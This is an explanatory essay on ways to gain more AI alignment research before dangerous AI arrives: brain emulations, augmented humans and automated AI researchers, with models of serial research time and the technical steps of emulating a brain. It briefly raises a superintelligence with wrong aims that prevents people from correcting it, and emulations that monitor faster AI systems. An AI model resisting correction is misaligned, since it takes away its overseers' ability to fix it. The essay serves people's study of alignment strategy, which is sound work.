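# Buying time for AI alignment research with brain emulations, augmented humans and automated researchers

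## What does it mean to buy research time?

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, including systems more capable than the people who build them. Alignment research is work on this problem, and capabilities research is work on making AI systems more capable. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people, and a superintelligence is one far more capable than the best people in nearly every field. Developers can usually correct a badly aligned chatbot after release, but a superintelligence with the wrong aims might prevent them from correcting it. This is why many researchers want to solve alignment before anyone builds a superintelligence.

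Nobody knows how much research it will take to solve alignment, or how many years remain to do it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that began working on the problem around 2003, wrote in its strategy update that the field was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction (MIRI, 2024). In a poll from autumn 2023, its researchers' median forecast was that AGI was nine years away. A reader replying to the update thought MIRI was too pessimistic. The reader argued that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach, so the lack of results so far was weak evidence about what ten more years could bring.

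The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, better AI systems help produce even better ones. In the other, AI systems that people can safely use help with safety work, which lets people safely use stronger systems. He warns that if the first loop runs at full speed while alignment research still depends on human researchers, who are slow and few, alignment will fall behind unless the problem turns out to need little work or somebody holds back capabilities research.

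Several proposals aim to get more alignment research done per year of calendar time, the time that passes in the outside world before dangerous AI arrives. They differ in what they would change about the researchers.

### Faster, more numerous or better researchers

Suppose dangerous AI will arrive in ten years, and solving alignment requires answering twenty questions that each take a competent researcher one year. One researcher working alone would need twenty years and miss the deadline. If the questions are independent, ten researchers could finish in two years by dividing them up. A single researcher who thinks ten times as fast would also finish in two years.

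Now suppose that nobody can start on a question until the previous one is answered. The nine colleagues have to wait, so the project takes twenty years again, while the fast researcher still needs two. Or suppose that neither she nor anyone of similar ability could ever answer the twelfth question. More people or more speed would then only get the project to that question sooner, and answering it would take a more capable researcher.

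A project's serial research time is the length of its longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. It is one year if the twenty questions are independent and twenty years if they form a chain. Parallel labour, meaning work that many people can do at the same time, cannot make a project shorter than this. Nate Soares of MIRI has argued that much of alignment research forms such chains. The example overstates the fast researcher's advantage because it treats research as pure thought, but experiments also take time.

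The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew much the same distinction for machines in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), between speed, collective and quality superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for a reading group on the book that year, compares these to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes and baking better cakes. The notes also give the example of finding a single fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at once do only a little better than one. Groups have to divide up the task and spend time talking to each other. Their one possible advantage is that ten people bring ten different backgrounds, though a single fast mind could also try different approaches in turn.

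### How slowing AI development differs

A pause postpones the deadline without changing the researchers. In a 2023 *TIME* article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a worldwide shutdown of the large computer clusters on which companies train the strongest AI systems. MIRI has since made an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI its main policy goal, partly because it has lost hope that technical work will succeed in time without one. Carlsmith uses the broader term "capability restraint" for steering, slowing or stopping AI development when safety requires it, whether through a single company's caution or a treaty.

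The two approaches multiply each other, as a little arithmetic shows. Let *T* be the number of calendar years before the deadline, *c* the years it takes to develop some means of speeding researchers up, and *s* the speed-up it gives. If thinking is the only bottleneck, and *c* is less than *T*, the research time available to one continuous line of work is

*c* + *s*(*T* − *c*).

If ten years are left and a tenfold speed-up arrives after eight, the total is equivalent to 28 years of research at the original speed. A three-year pause raises it to 58. If the speed-up takes eleven years to arrive, it adds nothing without the pause, and the total with the pause is 31 years. Each year of pause therefore adds more research once fast researchers exist, and a slow route to fast researchers may be worthless without a pause.

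Carlsmith suggests that if the world can only manage a limited amount of restraint, there is a case for using it when AI systems are already good enough to help greatly with safety but cannot yet overpower humanity. He does not consider the case decisive. Early restraint might make later restraint easier by giving governments and companies practice, and outsiders have good reason to doubt that a plan to race ahead and stop just before AI becomes too dangerous will work.

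### Three proposals

The first proposal relies on whole brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces a particular brain closely enough to think and act as that brain would. Anna Salamon presented the idea as a safety strategy at the AGI-11 research conference in 2011. She developed the talk with Carl Shulman when both worked at MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. MIRI (2014) later released the video and transcript. The idea already had support before the talk. In her abstract, *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon mentions an informal poll at a 2009 workshop in which the vast majority of participants thought that emulation would allow a safer entrance to AGI.

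In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, she based her central calculation on the race to build the nuclear bomb, in which she said the United States was four years ahead of the next country. If the leader of an AI race had a similar lead, reached emulation first and had enough hardware to run its emulated researchers a thousand times faster than people, they would have the equivalent of four thousand years to design safety measures. At a hundredfold speed-up, which she also mentioned, they would have four hundred.

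Speed would also change which kinds of research are most productive. To a researcher running a thousand times faster, a one-hour computation would seem to take about six weeks. Thinking would be much faster relative to computing, which Salamon expected to favour deep theoretical understanding over brute-force methods. Emulations could also be copied many times, and they could monitor later, less humanlike AI systems at closer to those systems' own speed.

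Salamon concluded only that the option deserved investigation. Emulated people could also design AGI faster, so a world with emulations would soon change. She was least sure that anyone could make emulation come first, because the three inputs to emulation (hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience) would also speed up brain-like AI. Shulman soon took up a harder case in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?* (2012).

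The second proposal is intelligence amplification, which means raising people's ability to solve hard problems by biological or technical means. Yudkowsky discussed augmenting humans as an alternative to AI in a 2008 book chapter, *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, and has since become the best-known advocate of doing it first. He and Soares explain why in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They think alignment is solvable in principle, but that people at today's level of ability cannot reliably tell a real solution from one that merely feels right, much as alchemists could not tell that they were failing to understand metals. Chemistry survived centuries of such errors, but they argue that a single error with superintelligence may be humanity's last. They hope that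 people one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or John von Neumann would notice their own rationalisations and stop expecting success from approaches that would fail.

Augmenting humans could produce better researchers, but it buys no time by itself. Yudkowsky and Soares say that even a large number of augmented researchers would need years or decades, and that augmentation is not a plan for surviving an AI breakthrough in 2028 or 2032. They want the AI companies shut down first. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who also favours augmentation, likewise describes Yudkowsky's position as delaying AI first and then having very smart people solve alignment. This proposal overlaps with the first one, since MIRI's update gives uploading, another word for emulation, as an example of the augmentation Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

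The third proposal is to have AI do the research. Jan Leike, then on OpenAI's alignment team, set it out in *Alignment MVP* (2022). In business, an MVP, or minimum viable product, is the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. Leike's version is an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems. It would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because machines can work faster and try more things in parallel. It also would not need access to the open internet or have to disclose everything it had learned, as long as it sometimes produced something helpful.

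Leike thought a shortage of talent was the main thing holding the field back, because there were more promising projects than people to pursue them. An automated alignment researcher is an AI agent that proposes alignment ideas, runs the experiments and interprets the results with little human help. It would let an organisation turn money and computing power into research. Leike also thought that, because judging an idea is often easier than having one, people might ask a model for a million alignment ideas and keep the best. That would help with the twelfth question in the example above if somebody could recognise the right answer, but whether people can evaluate alignment research well enough to do so is disputed.

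Leike acknowledged that the plan's main drawback is that much empirical alignment research involves the same daily work as other machine learning research, so a system that could do alignment research might speed up the rest of the field even more. He thought machine learning would probably be automated anyway. OpenAI adopted the plan. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Leike describes a new team, led by him and Ilya Sutskever, that aimed to build a trustworthy, human-level AI alignment researcher and use it to help solve the alignment of superintelligence within four years.

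### Carlsmith's two paths

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith sorts these proposals by who does the work. He borrows Leike's term "alignment MVP" but sets a higher bar, using it to mean AI that can safely do all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. "Enhanced human labor" is human work of much higher quality than any available today, whether it comes from emulations, biological changes or devices such as brain-computer interfaces.

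Carlsmith compares both with a path on which ordinary people work out how to align a superintelligence unaided. He argues that building an alignment MVP is no harder than that, since an aligned superintelligence would itself qualify as one. People who could never align a superintelligence alone might still do so with an MVP's help. If they can't build an MVP, or if it proves insufficient, they can either never build superintelligence or turn to enhanced human labour. Carlsmith adds that anyone who thinks top-level AI researchers would fail should explain why enhanced humans would do better. Yudkowsky and Soares offer an explanation in their claim about people who can tell when they are wrong, but nobody has yet been able to test it.

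Carlsmith expects human-like values by default only from enhanced human labour. An AI system gets its motives from training, and finding training that produces suitable ones is already part of the alignment problem. An enhanced person starts with human motives, and a faithful emulation copies a person's motives along with their skills, because both depend on the same brain. In a footnote to *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), Carlsmith counts an emulation too crude to preserve its original's motives as AI labour, so his claim is partly true by definition, and "by default" assumes that the copying worked. He also allows that AI motives might sometimes be easier to get right, since developers shape them much more actively, and he warns that human motives don't guarantee safety.

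Enhanced people who think with biological brains are still slow and cannot be copied. Emulation is the only form of enhanced human labour Carlsmith knows of that avoids both limits, and he considers using AI to develop it quickly. He expects that most versions of even this plan would need considerable restraint on capabilities research in the meantime. He doubts the world will manage a long pause, so he puts automated alignment research first. Yudkowsky and Soares reject that order because they think an AI that could solve a problem the best human researchers cannot would already be capable enough to be dangerous.

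## When does faster thinking shorten a research project?

The example of the twenty questions left out experiments and waiting for other people, which take just as long however fast the researcher thinks.

Suppose a project takes a time *T*, and thinking makes up a share *p* of it. If the researchers start to think *s* times as fast, the thinking takes *pT*/*s* instead of *pT*, while everything else still takes (1 − *p*)*T*. Dividing the old total by the new one gives the speed-up of the whole project:

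1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

As *s* grows, *p*/*s* shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − *p*), so a project that is half thinking can never go more than twice as fast. This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who pointed out in 1967 that extra processors only help with the part of a program that can be divided among them. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the law to people working with AI, where the limit comes from the novel part of a task, which the AI system cannot take over.

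Take an invented project that needs ten years: six of thinking, three of experiments and one of waiting on institutions.

| Researchers | Thinking | Experiments | Waiting | Total (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Thinking 5 times as fast | 1.2 | 3 | 1 | 5.2 |
| Thinking 100 times as fast | 0.06 | 3 | 1 | 4.06 |
| 100 copies at normal speed that can share half the thinking | 3.03 | 3 | 1 | 7.03 |

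Thinking five times as fast saves 4.8 years. Increasing that to a hundred times as fast saves only another 1.14 years, and no speed brings the total below four years. The hundred copies take longer than one researcher thinking at five times normal speed, because three years of the thinking must be done in sequence. If the copies also thought five times as fast, they would need about 4.6 years.

The same arithmetic lowers the largest estimates of the research time gained from emulation. If the research in Salamon's calculation had the same mix of thinking, experiments and waiting as the invented project, her four-year lead would yield about ten years of research instead of four thousand.

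### Changing the project to suit the researchers

Amdahl's law assumes that the project stays the same. If fast researchers turned to theory, as Salamon expected, they could get below the four-year floor. At a hundred times normal speed, a team could do eighteen years' worth of thinking, three times what the original plan called for, in about nine weeks. If the extra thought let them skip one year of experiments, the project would take 3.18 years. They might also learn more from experiments that other people had already done. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) mentions reusing existing data as one way for AI researchers to get around slow experiments.

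*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) contains a formula for how far such substitution can go. In its model AI can do a share α of research tasks, and people have to do the rest. A number σ, here below one, measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less work on another. Even with unlimited computing power, research capacity cannot exceed

*L* / (1 − α)<sup>1/(1 − σ)</sup>,

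where *L* is the amount of human labour. If no task can make up for any other, σ is zero and the formula reduces to Amdahl's limit, so automating 60 per cent of the tasks multiplies capacity by at most 2.5. If σ is 0.5, the limit is 6.25. An estimate of how much AI could speed up a field therefore depends heavily on a number that is hard to observe. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, likewise concludes that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are.

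Alignment research has no fixed list of tasks, so it may be more useful to ask how much research can be done before a deadline than how quickly a project can be finished. Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of work, so it understates what fast thinkers could do by the deadline, provided that more thought is useful. But if alignment depends on facts about particular AI systems that nobody can work out in advance, the time needed to study those systems would again set a minimum on how long the research takes.

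### What fast minds still wait for

Faster thinking speeds up reading, deriving results, writing code and looking for flaws in an argument. It also speeds up debate, as long as everyone taking part is equally fast. If a researcher running at a hundred times normal speed asks an ordinary colleague a question and gets the answer ten minutes later, she experiences a wait of almost seventeen hours.

A training run takes the same time however fast the researchers think. Training adjusts a neural network in a long series of small steps, each starting from the result of the one before. Cells, animals and human volunteers also respond at their own pace. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), which asks when a crash programme could build AGI, concludes that money shortens a project when teams can try several approaches at once and quickly find out which work. Money helps much less when the sub-problems must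 be solved in sequence or need long training in the physical world.

Institutions also cause delays. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists ethics approval for work on people and animals, biosafety approval, and legal agreements between universities over data and materials, which take many months. Hiring is slow, and training a scientist to work independently takes years. Revising a paper for peer review can also take years. Most alignment experiments need few of these permissions, because they run on computers inside a single company. Projects to scan brains or enhance people need many of them, so faster thinking would speed up alignment research more than the development of emulation or human augmentation.

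Some experiments can run at the same time, though. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI agent that enters machine-learning competitions. It notes that an agent that waits for each training run to finish can test only about one to twenty candidate solutions a day on the heavier tasks. The *AIRA2* agent keeps eight graphics processors busy, starting a new experiment whenever one becomes free, and so runs about eight times as many experiments in the same period. *ENPIRE* (2026) also runs experiments in parallel, but on physical robots. Each robot has its own AI agent, and the agents test different hypotheses and copy successful methods from one another. Adding more pairs of robots and agents greatly reduces the time needed to find a reliable way to perform a task.

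Both results reduce the minimum time a project takes, but not to zero. Suppose that two of the three years of experiments in the invented project could run side by side on eight machines. Those two years of experiments would then take three months. The remaining year of experiments would still take a year, because each experiment depends on the one before. A team thinking a hundred times as fast would finish the whole project in 2.31 years.

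### Is alignment research a long chain?

Soares argued in 2022 that serial work is the bottleneck in alignment. In his toy model, the problem takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into separate five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four 25-year pieces, and adding people doesn't speed up any of them. If AGI is 26 years away in this model, work that brings it two years closer is fatal even if it completes all 900 parallel person-years, because the remaining 24 years are too few to finish a 25-year piece.

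He was replying to researchers who defended work that advances both capabilities and alignment by arguing that it advances alignment more. He thought they were giving up serial time to gain parallel labour, which was not the scarce input.

Soares considers close observation of existing AI systems the more parallel kind of alignment work, because many people can do it at once. The search for the right concepts is more serial. He thinks work like Einstein's general relativity or Alexander Grothendieck's reworking of algebraic geometry requires somebody to withdraw for years and rebuild a subject's ideas. He also thinks fields often develop around slightly wrong concepts, which persist until a new generation learns enough to see the problem and is young enough to approach it differently. If alignment needs three rounds of such correction, even a large field will not complete them in five years.

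A reader objected that Soares had taken all his examples of serial work from mathematics and theory, whereas engineering goes much faster when more people join, as it does in wartime. Soares's side replied that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows even in principle how to do it, but that many engineers could help carry out a framework once someone has found one. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether existing methods already provide enough of a framework.

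Faster thinking would help with part of Soares's worry. At ten times normal speed, 25 years of pure thought would take two and a half years. But if progress requires new people who did not grow up with the old concepts, speeding up existing researchers would not be enough. Someone would have to train new minds, though fast minds might also learn faster.

### Christiano's objection

Yudkowsky (2013) made an earlier version of the argument about economic growth. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (FAI is "friendly AI", then his term for aligned AI), he suggested that faster growth was probably bad news. As Katja Grace summarises his reasoning in *economic growth and parallelization of work*, safety research probably depends more than other AI research on insights that build on one another, so it is harder to divide among many workers and falls behind when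 a richer economy pays for more of everything. Yudkowsky also expected unfriendly AI to benefit more than friendly AI from computing power.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later worked at OpenAI, replied that this required five claims to be true. The first was that the future will depend mainly on whether AI is friendly. The second was that AI will arrive quite soon, with the relevant work already under way. The third was that the outcome will depend mostly on having a theory of how an AI system can keep its goals stable, and the fourth was that the main extra difficulty of finding that theory is its serial depth. The fifth was that a one per cent boost to the economy in a given year makes a real difference to how parallel the relevant research is. Christiano did not see how anyone could give any of these claims a probability above one half, and he put the probability of all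 five together below one per cent.

Yudkowsky answered that almost any event looks improbable if someone breaks it into enough steps and multiplies their probabilities. A sceptic could have used this method to "show" that nobody would land on the moon, by listing steps that proved unnecessary and ignoring other routes. The claims may also support one another, so anyone who accepts the first three should find the fourth more likely. Multiplying five probabilities of 50 per cent gives about 3 per cent, but if each claim is 90 per cent likely given the ones before it, the result is 59 per cent. Christiano did not accept that he had committed a fallacy. He thought that detailed stories about the future are unlikely in advance, including the ones that later come true.

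Christiano argued that nobody knew safety research to be serial, without claiming that it was parallel. He offered other possibilities, such as that there might be two broad approaches to AI, one of which happens to turn out well. In some of these cases, having more people working at the same time would help. He also found it odd to think that adding people to a dam project would make the builders less likely to understand the dam by the time they had built it.

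Another participant, Wei Dai, showed that calendar time can matter even if all the work is parallel. Suppose unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and friendly AI takes 2,000, and the world puts ten units a year into unfriendly AI and one into friendly AI. Without growth, unfriendly AI arrives after a hundred years. If both efforts grow by 5 per cent a year, it arrives after about 35. Unfriendly AI comes first in both cases unless something changes, and growth leaves less time for such a change.

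Christiano has since given a different reason for worrying less about serial time. He expects the great majority of effective safety work to happen when researchers have AI systems that are much closer to being dangerous, because they can then observe serious failures and test remedies. Soares had already responded to this kind of argument. He said that many people may join the field at that point, but only a few years will remain, so they will add plenty of parallel labour and almost no serial time.

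This reply assumes that the newcomers think at human speed. AI systems or emulations running many times faster could fit decades of serial thought into the last few years before the deadline. The disagreement therefore affects what kind of help to look for. A few very fast researchers are more useful than a large number at ordinary speed if Soares is right about the chains, but the larger group may be enough if alignment divides up well.

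### Why researchers may not add up

In 2023 Soares gave a second reason for doubting that more people would help. He said that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that a team four times as large does not finish in about a quarter of the time. People with the ability and drive to lead research each seemed to pursue a new direction. He said that Yudkowsky's and Christiano's programmes gained nothing from each other, and that John Wentworth's work did not speed up either programme. Colleagues and support staff might make one such person about twice as productive. Soares had tried several ways of getting research leaders to work in the same direction, and all had failed.

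He did not think the field was doing anything wrong. There are many possible directions, few people have a productive intuition, and each new intuition is likely to suggest a different direction. But if every direction would take thirty years of study to succeed, adding researchers can't bring success sooner than thirty years after work on the first direction began.

A commenter disputes this last step. Suppose each direction's chance of success stays the same from year to year, and success takes thirty years on average. If *n* people pursue *n* independent directions, the chance that at least one succeeds in any short period is about *n* times as high, so the first success comes after 30/*n* years on average. Ten researchers who never speak to one another would need an average of three years, the same as if their work had stacked perfectly.

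Real research presumably falls between these two models, because it involves both luck and a minimum amount of work. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that every direction needs twenty years of work plus a random amount of additional time that averages ten years. One researcher then needs thirty years on average, ten independent researchers need 21, and a hundred need 20.1. Adding researchers reduces the delay from bad luck but can't shorten the twenty years of work. A single researcher who thinks ten times as fast needs three years on average, if the work is all thought.

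### Stepping on toes

Economists who model innovation usually make the rate of progress proportional to *R*<sup>λ</sup>, where *R* is the amount of research effort and λ determines how much adding researchers raises the rate. When λ is below one, doubling the effort less than doubles the rate. They call this "stepping on toes", because people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's results.

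*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a λ of 3/4, so doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, and multiplying it by a hundred makes progress about 32 times as fast. Making each researcher think faster avoids these diminishing returns from adding researchers. If the same hardware could run either a hundred minds at normal speed or ten minds at ten times normal speed, the ten fast minds would make progress 56 times as fast as one ordinary researcher, if their work consisted only of thinking. Emulations can trade numbers for speed only up to the maximum speed their hardware allows.

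The value of λ is hard to estimate from history because ideas also get harder to find as a field advances. A second exponent, β, measures how quickly that happens. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated β at 3.1 for the economy from 1930 to 2015, assuming that λ was one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* pairs its λ of 3/4 with a β of 2.4. Both pairs fit much the same record of growing research effort and steady progress, which could mean either that researchers got in each other's way or that the problems got harder a little faster. The difference hardly mattered while the number of researchers grew by a few per cent a year, but it matters a great deal if AI multiplies that number by a thousand.

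A constant λ also implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in an afternoon. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which comes from the same tradition, concludes from historical data that AI systems that automate AI research could improve themselves faster than the remaining problems get harder.

### Trammell's ceiling

Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, thinks this extends the old models too far. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) imagines a factory where engineers want to make robots more cheaply. No number of engineers with today's tools could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. A good simulator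 of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but somebody would have to build it first.

Trammell therefore adds what he calls parallelization technology, the tools and methods that let researchers divide up work, coordinate it and combine the results. Effective research effort is then min(*R*, *P*), where *R* is raw research input and *P* is the most input that these tools can absorb. If existing tools can keep ten thousand researchers usefully busy on a problem, another million add nothing until the tools improve. Trammell thinks that *P* has usually exceeded *R* because researchers were scarce. Automation could reverse this by making them abundant.

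What happens after automation depends on how quickly the ceiling rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as research inputs, it never gets in the way and the conventional forecasts hold.
- If it rises faster than the technological frontier but more slowly than research inputs, progress still explodes, but more slowly.
- If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

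Trammell gives two reasons why AI research has a ceiling. Experiments contain computations that have to run in sequence, and only better technology, such as faster chips, can speed these up. Researchers also have to keep their plans from overlapping and learn from one another's results. Brooks's law, a 1975 rule about software teams, suggests how much harder this coordination gets as a team grows. Ten people form 45 pairs who may need to talk to each other, and a hundred form 4,950.

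Automated researchers should find coordination easier than people do. New copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and records without years of education, so Trammell expects the ceiling to jump once when machines take over from people. He also expects AI to speed up research in ways that don't depend on the number of researchers, such as by making each copy more intelligent. He argues that forecasts leave out the ceiling and that researchers have barely studied it, but he does not claim that it will delay an intelligence explosion.

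The model is about technology in general, but we can also use it to restate Soares's complaint. If alignment researchers do not stack, very few people can usefully do conceptual work on the same direction, perhaps only a handful. Millions of automated researchers would then have to find millions of worthwhile directions, or first work out how to collaborate on one.

Trammell suggests measuring the ceiling by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem and a fixed amount of time. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with software in *Agensh*, giving teams of agents, all running the same model, six hours to rebuild existing programs without internet access. On pandoc, a document converter, one agent's version passed 34 per cent of the tests. A team of 128 reached 51 per cent and a team of 1,024 reached 55 per cent, so the last eightfold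 increase in agents added about four points. Larger teams also progressed faster. Eight agents first exceeded 30 per cent at the 90-minute checkpoint, and 128 agents did so at the 30-minute checkpoint. With perfect division of labour, sixteen times as many agents would have cut 90 minutes to under six, but the checkpoints are too far apart to show exactly when each team passed 30 per cent.

These results show that a thousand agents can work together without a manager and still gain something from their numbers. They don't measure the ceiling. The last tests may be harder to pass, and Trammell warns that an experiment has to separate that effect from crowding. Rebuilding a program whose behaviour the agents can check is also much easier to divide up than searching for new concepts.

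### A hundred Einsteins

The calculation in which ten independent researchers succeed ten times sooner assumes that they try different things, which copies of one mind may not do. Trammell remarks that even if every copy of a current AI model were as smart as Einstein, the copies would share the same biases, and a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. This similarity also weakens safety checks, since a copy may overlook whatever the original overlooked.

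*Stateless Language Agents* (2026) documents a small case in which four AI agents were rewriting a program that reads XML files, sharing notes and a log of their attempts. One agent raised the best score from 7.10 to 8.42, and a second built on that version. Both then chose the same next feature and submitted it two minutes apart, with identical scores of 8.74. The second agent had read the shared log only at the start of its session, before the first submitted its new version. Both noticed the duplication only after one of them had wasted its effort.

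More communication is only a partial remedy. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) compares single agents with groups of four on four tasks. Working in parallel helped on three, and raised the average best score on one of those by 21 per cent. It didn't help on the task most like AI research, improving the training of a small language model. The agents' progress levelled off even when they could communicate. Making them discard their session history and start afresh helped more. This loosely parallels Soares's point about new generations, and starting a new generation of software takes very little effort.

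Giving copies different jobs also helps. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) tests teams of AI agents on making low-level programs for graphics processors run faster. Teams that shared their experience and had specialised roles produced programs with 1.9 to 27.5 per cent less delay than agents exploring independently. They beat teams that shared experience but had no specialised roles by 1.3 to 33.9 per cent. The improvement appeared in all seven comparisons but was very small in some.

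Assigning roles to copies makes them work on different parts of a problem, but it doesn't necessarily give them different intuitions about it, as the Einstein and Bohr example requires. Trammell expects that developers will eventually be able to vary intuitions too, since they can alter an artificial network far more freely than a brain, and that AI teams could then become more varied than human ones. Emulations would start with an advantage in variety if the project scanned many different people, but a project that ran a thousand copies of one brilliant researcher would have the hundred-Einsteins problem from the start.

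## What must be measured and modelled to emulate a human brain?

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) is a roadmap for emulating a human brain, drawn up after a 2007 workshop in Oxford. The basic plan is to scan a brain's structure in detail and build a software model from the scan.

A simulation of a brain only has to produce the same outward results as the original, while an emulation also has to reproduce the internal process that causes them. Formally, a brain has a state *x*(*t*), which changes with its inputs *I* by some rule *f*, so that *x*(*t* + 1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)). A model simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and emulates it if the model's own rule is also equivalent to *f*.

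*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference between imitation and emulation with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none. An emulated alignment researcher would mostly face questions that the original never answered, so imitating the original's past work would not be enough.

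### From a preserved brain to a running model

The pipeline starts after death, because scanning at the necessary resolution destroys the tissue. Technicians first soak the brain in chemicals that fix its structure. This loses anything the brain held only as ongoing activity, so an emulation would probably not remember the period just before the scan. Sandberg and Bostrom expect the rest of the person to survive, because people have recovered with their identity intact after near-drowning in cold water temporarily stopped their brain activity.

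The scan has to pick out the gap between two neurons at a synapse, which is only 20 to 30 nanometres wide, and the finest nerve fibres, which are tens of nanometres across. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) therefore calls for voxels, or three-dimensional pixels, that measure 10 to 20 nanometres on each side.

Nearly all existing maps of synapses come from electron microscopy. Technicians cut the tissue into slices tens of nanometres thick and image them with a beam of electrons. The images show the outlines of neurons and their synapses clearly, but they reveal very little about molecular details, such as which neurotransmitter a synapse uses, which receptors respond to it, or which ion channels make a neuron easy or hard to excite.

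Expansion microscopy embeds tissue in a gel that swells, pulling the tissue's parts far enough apart for a light microscope to distinguish them. The best methods have a lateral resolution of about 20 nanometres. Antibodies with fluorescent labels can also mark chosen proteins, so the images can show chemistry as well as shape. But the expanded tissue is bulky. Schons calculates that a human brain expanded 24 times in each direction would fill about 18 cubic metres and weigh about 19 tonnes.

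X-rays pass through much thicker tissue than electrons do, so X-ray microscopy needs fewer slices and could be far faster. Researchers have used it to resolve details smaller than 40 nanometres, though only under specialised laboratory conditions. Like electron microscopy, it mainly shows shape, because few kinds of atom can serve as distinct labels under X-rays.

Software then traces each neuron from image to image. It sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or joins two together, and even rare errors add up over a long distance. A nerve fibre one centimetre long crosses about 330,000 slices, each 30 nanometres thick, so at one error per 100,000 slices the software would make about three errors on that fibre. People correct the errors by hand, which can take 40 hours or more for a complex mouse neuron. E11 Bio, a research organisation, is developing a way to avoid most of this work by making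 each neuron produce its own random combination of proteins, which serves as a barcode. But the neurons have to make these proteins themselves, so somebody would need to genetically alter the person's brain while they were alive.

A finished map shows which neurons connect, but a model also needs to specify how each one responds to its inputs. A detailed model of one neuron can have 50,000 adjustable parameters, and several incompatible settings may fit the same recordings. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want experiments that switch particular neurons on or off in living animals and measure how the others respond. Nobody can do this for every neuron in a human brain, so a project would have to learn how structure relates to activity from samples where it has measured both, then use that to infer how the remaining neurons behave. Schons mentions an encouraging result from Holler and colleagues,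 who reported in 2021 that the size of a synapse predicts its strength in part of the mouse cortex. A model also needs many properties other than strength.

The emulation also needs a body and surroundings, real or virtual. In Sandberg and Bostrom's design, one program runs the brain, another turns its motor signals into movements and sends back sensations, and a third simulates the environment. People deprived of sensation or movement develop intellectual and perceptual problems within days, so an emulation probably could not go long without either. The spinal cord stores some learned control of movement, so an emulation given a generic one might experience months of near-paralysis while it adapted. At a hundred times normal speed, three such months would take less than a day of real time.

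### How much detail is enough?

A model that tracked every atom in a brain would be far too large to run, so emulation depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. A system has scale separation if a coarse description can predict its behaviour without the finer details. Computers have it, because anyone who knows the bits in memory can work out what a program will do without following the electric currents in the chip. Turbulent fluids lack it, and if brains do too, emulation is infeasible.

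The roadmap lists eleven levels of detail, from broad mental functions at level 1 to quantum interactions at level 11. The debate is mostly about the middle levels.

| Level | What the model includes |
|---|---|
| 4 | Neurons that fire, and the changing states of their synapses |
| 5 | All of level 4, plus ion channels, currents and voltages at the membranes |
| 6 | All of level 5, plus concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules |
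| 7 | All of level 6, plus concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes |

The consensus in an informal poll at the 2007 workshop was that emulation would need a model between levels 4 and 6, and a scan with voxels of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Two participants thought that early emulations might need some elements from levels 8 and 9, which describe the structure and location of protein complexes inside cells.

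Sandberg and Bostrom supposed that builders could emulate a brain without understanding how intelligence arises. The builders would need a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part changes, and running the model would then produce intelligent behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom conceded that people need some understanding of the brain to choose the right data and test the result.

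The 2025 report keeps the roadmap's definition of emulation but changes the plan. The roadmap's three main capabilities were scanning, interpreting the scan and simulating the result. Zanichelli and colleagues give recording the activity of living brains the same weight as mapping and modelling, because a wiring diagram leaves much about each neuron undetermined. They call inferring function directly from structure "an unsolved challenge". They would also determine the necessary level of detail by experiment, starting with worms, young zebrafish and fruit flies, in which researchers can collect structure, activity and molecular data from the same animal.

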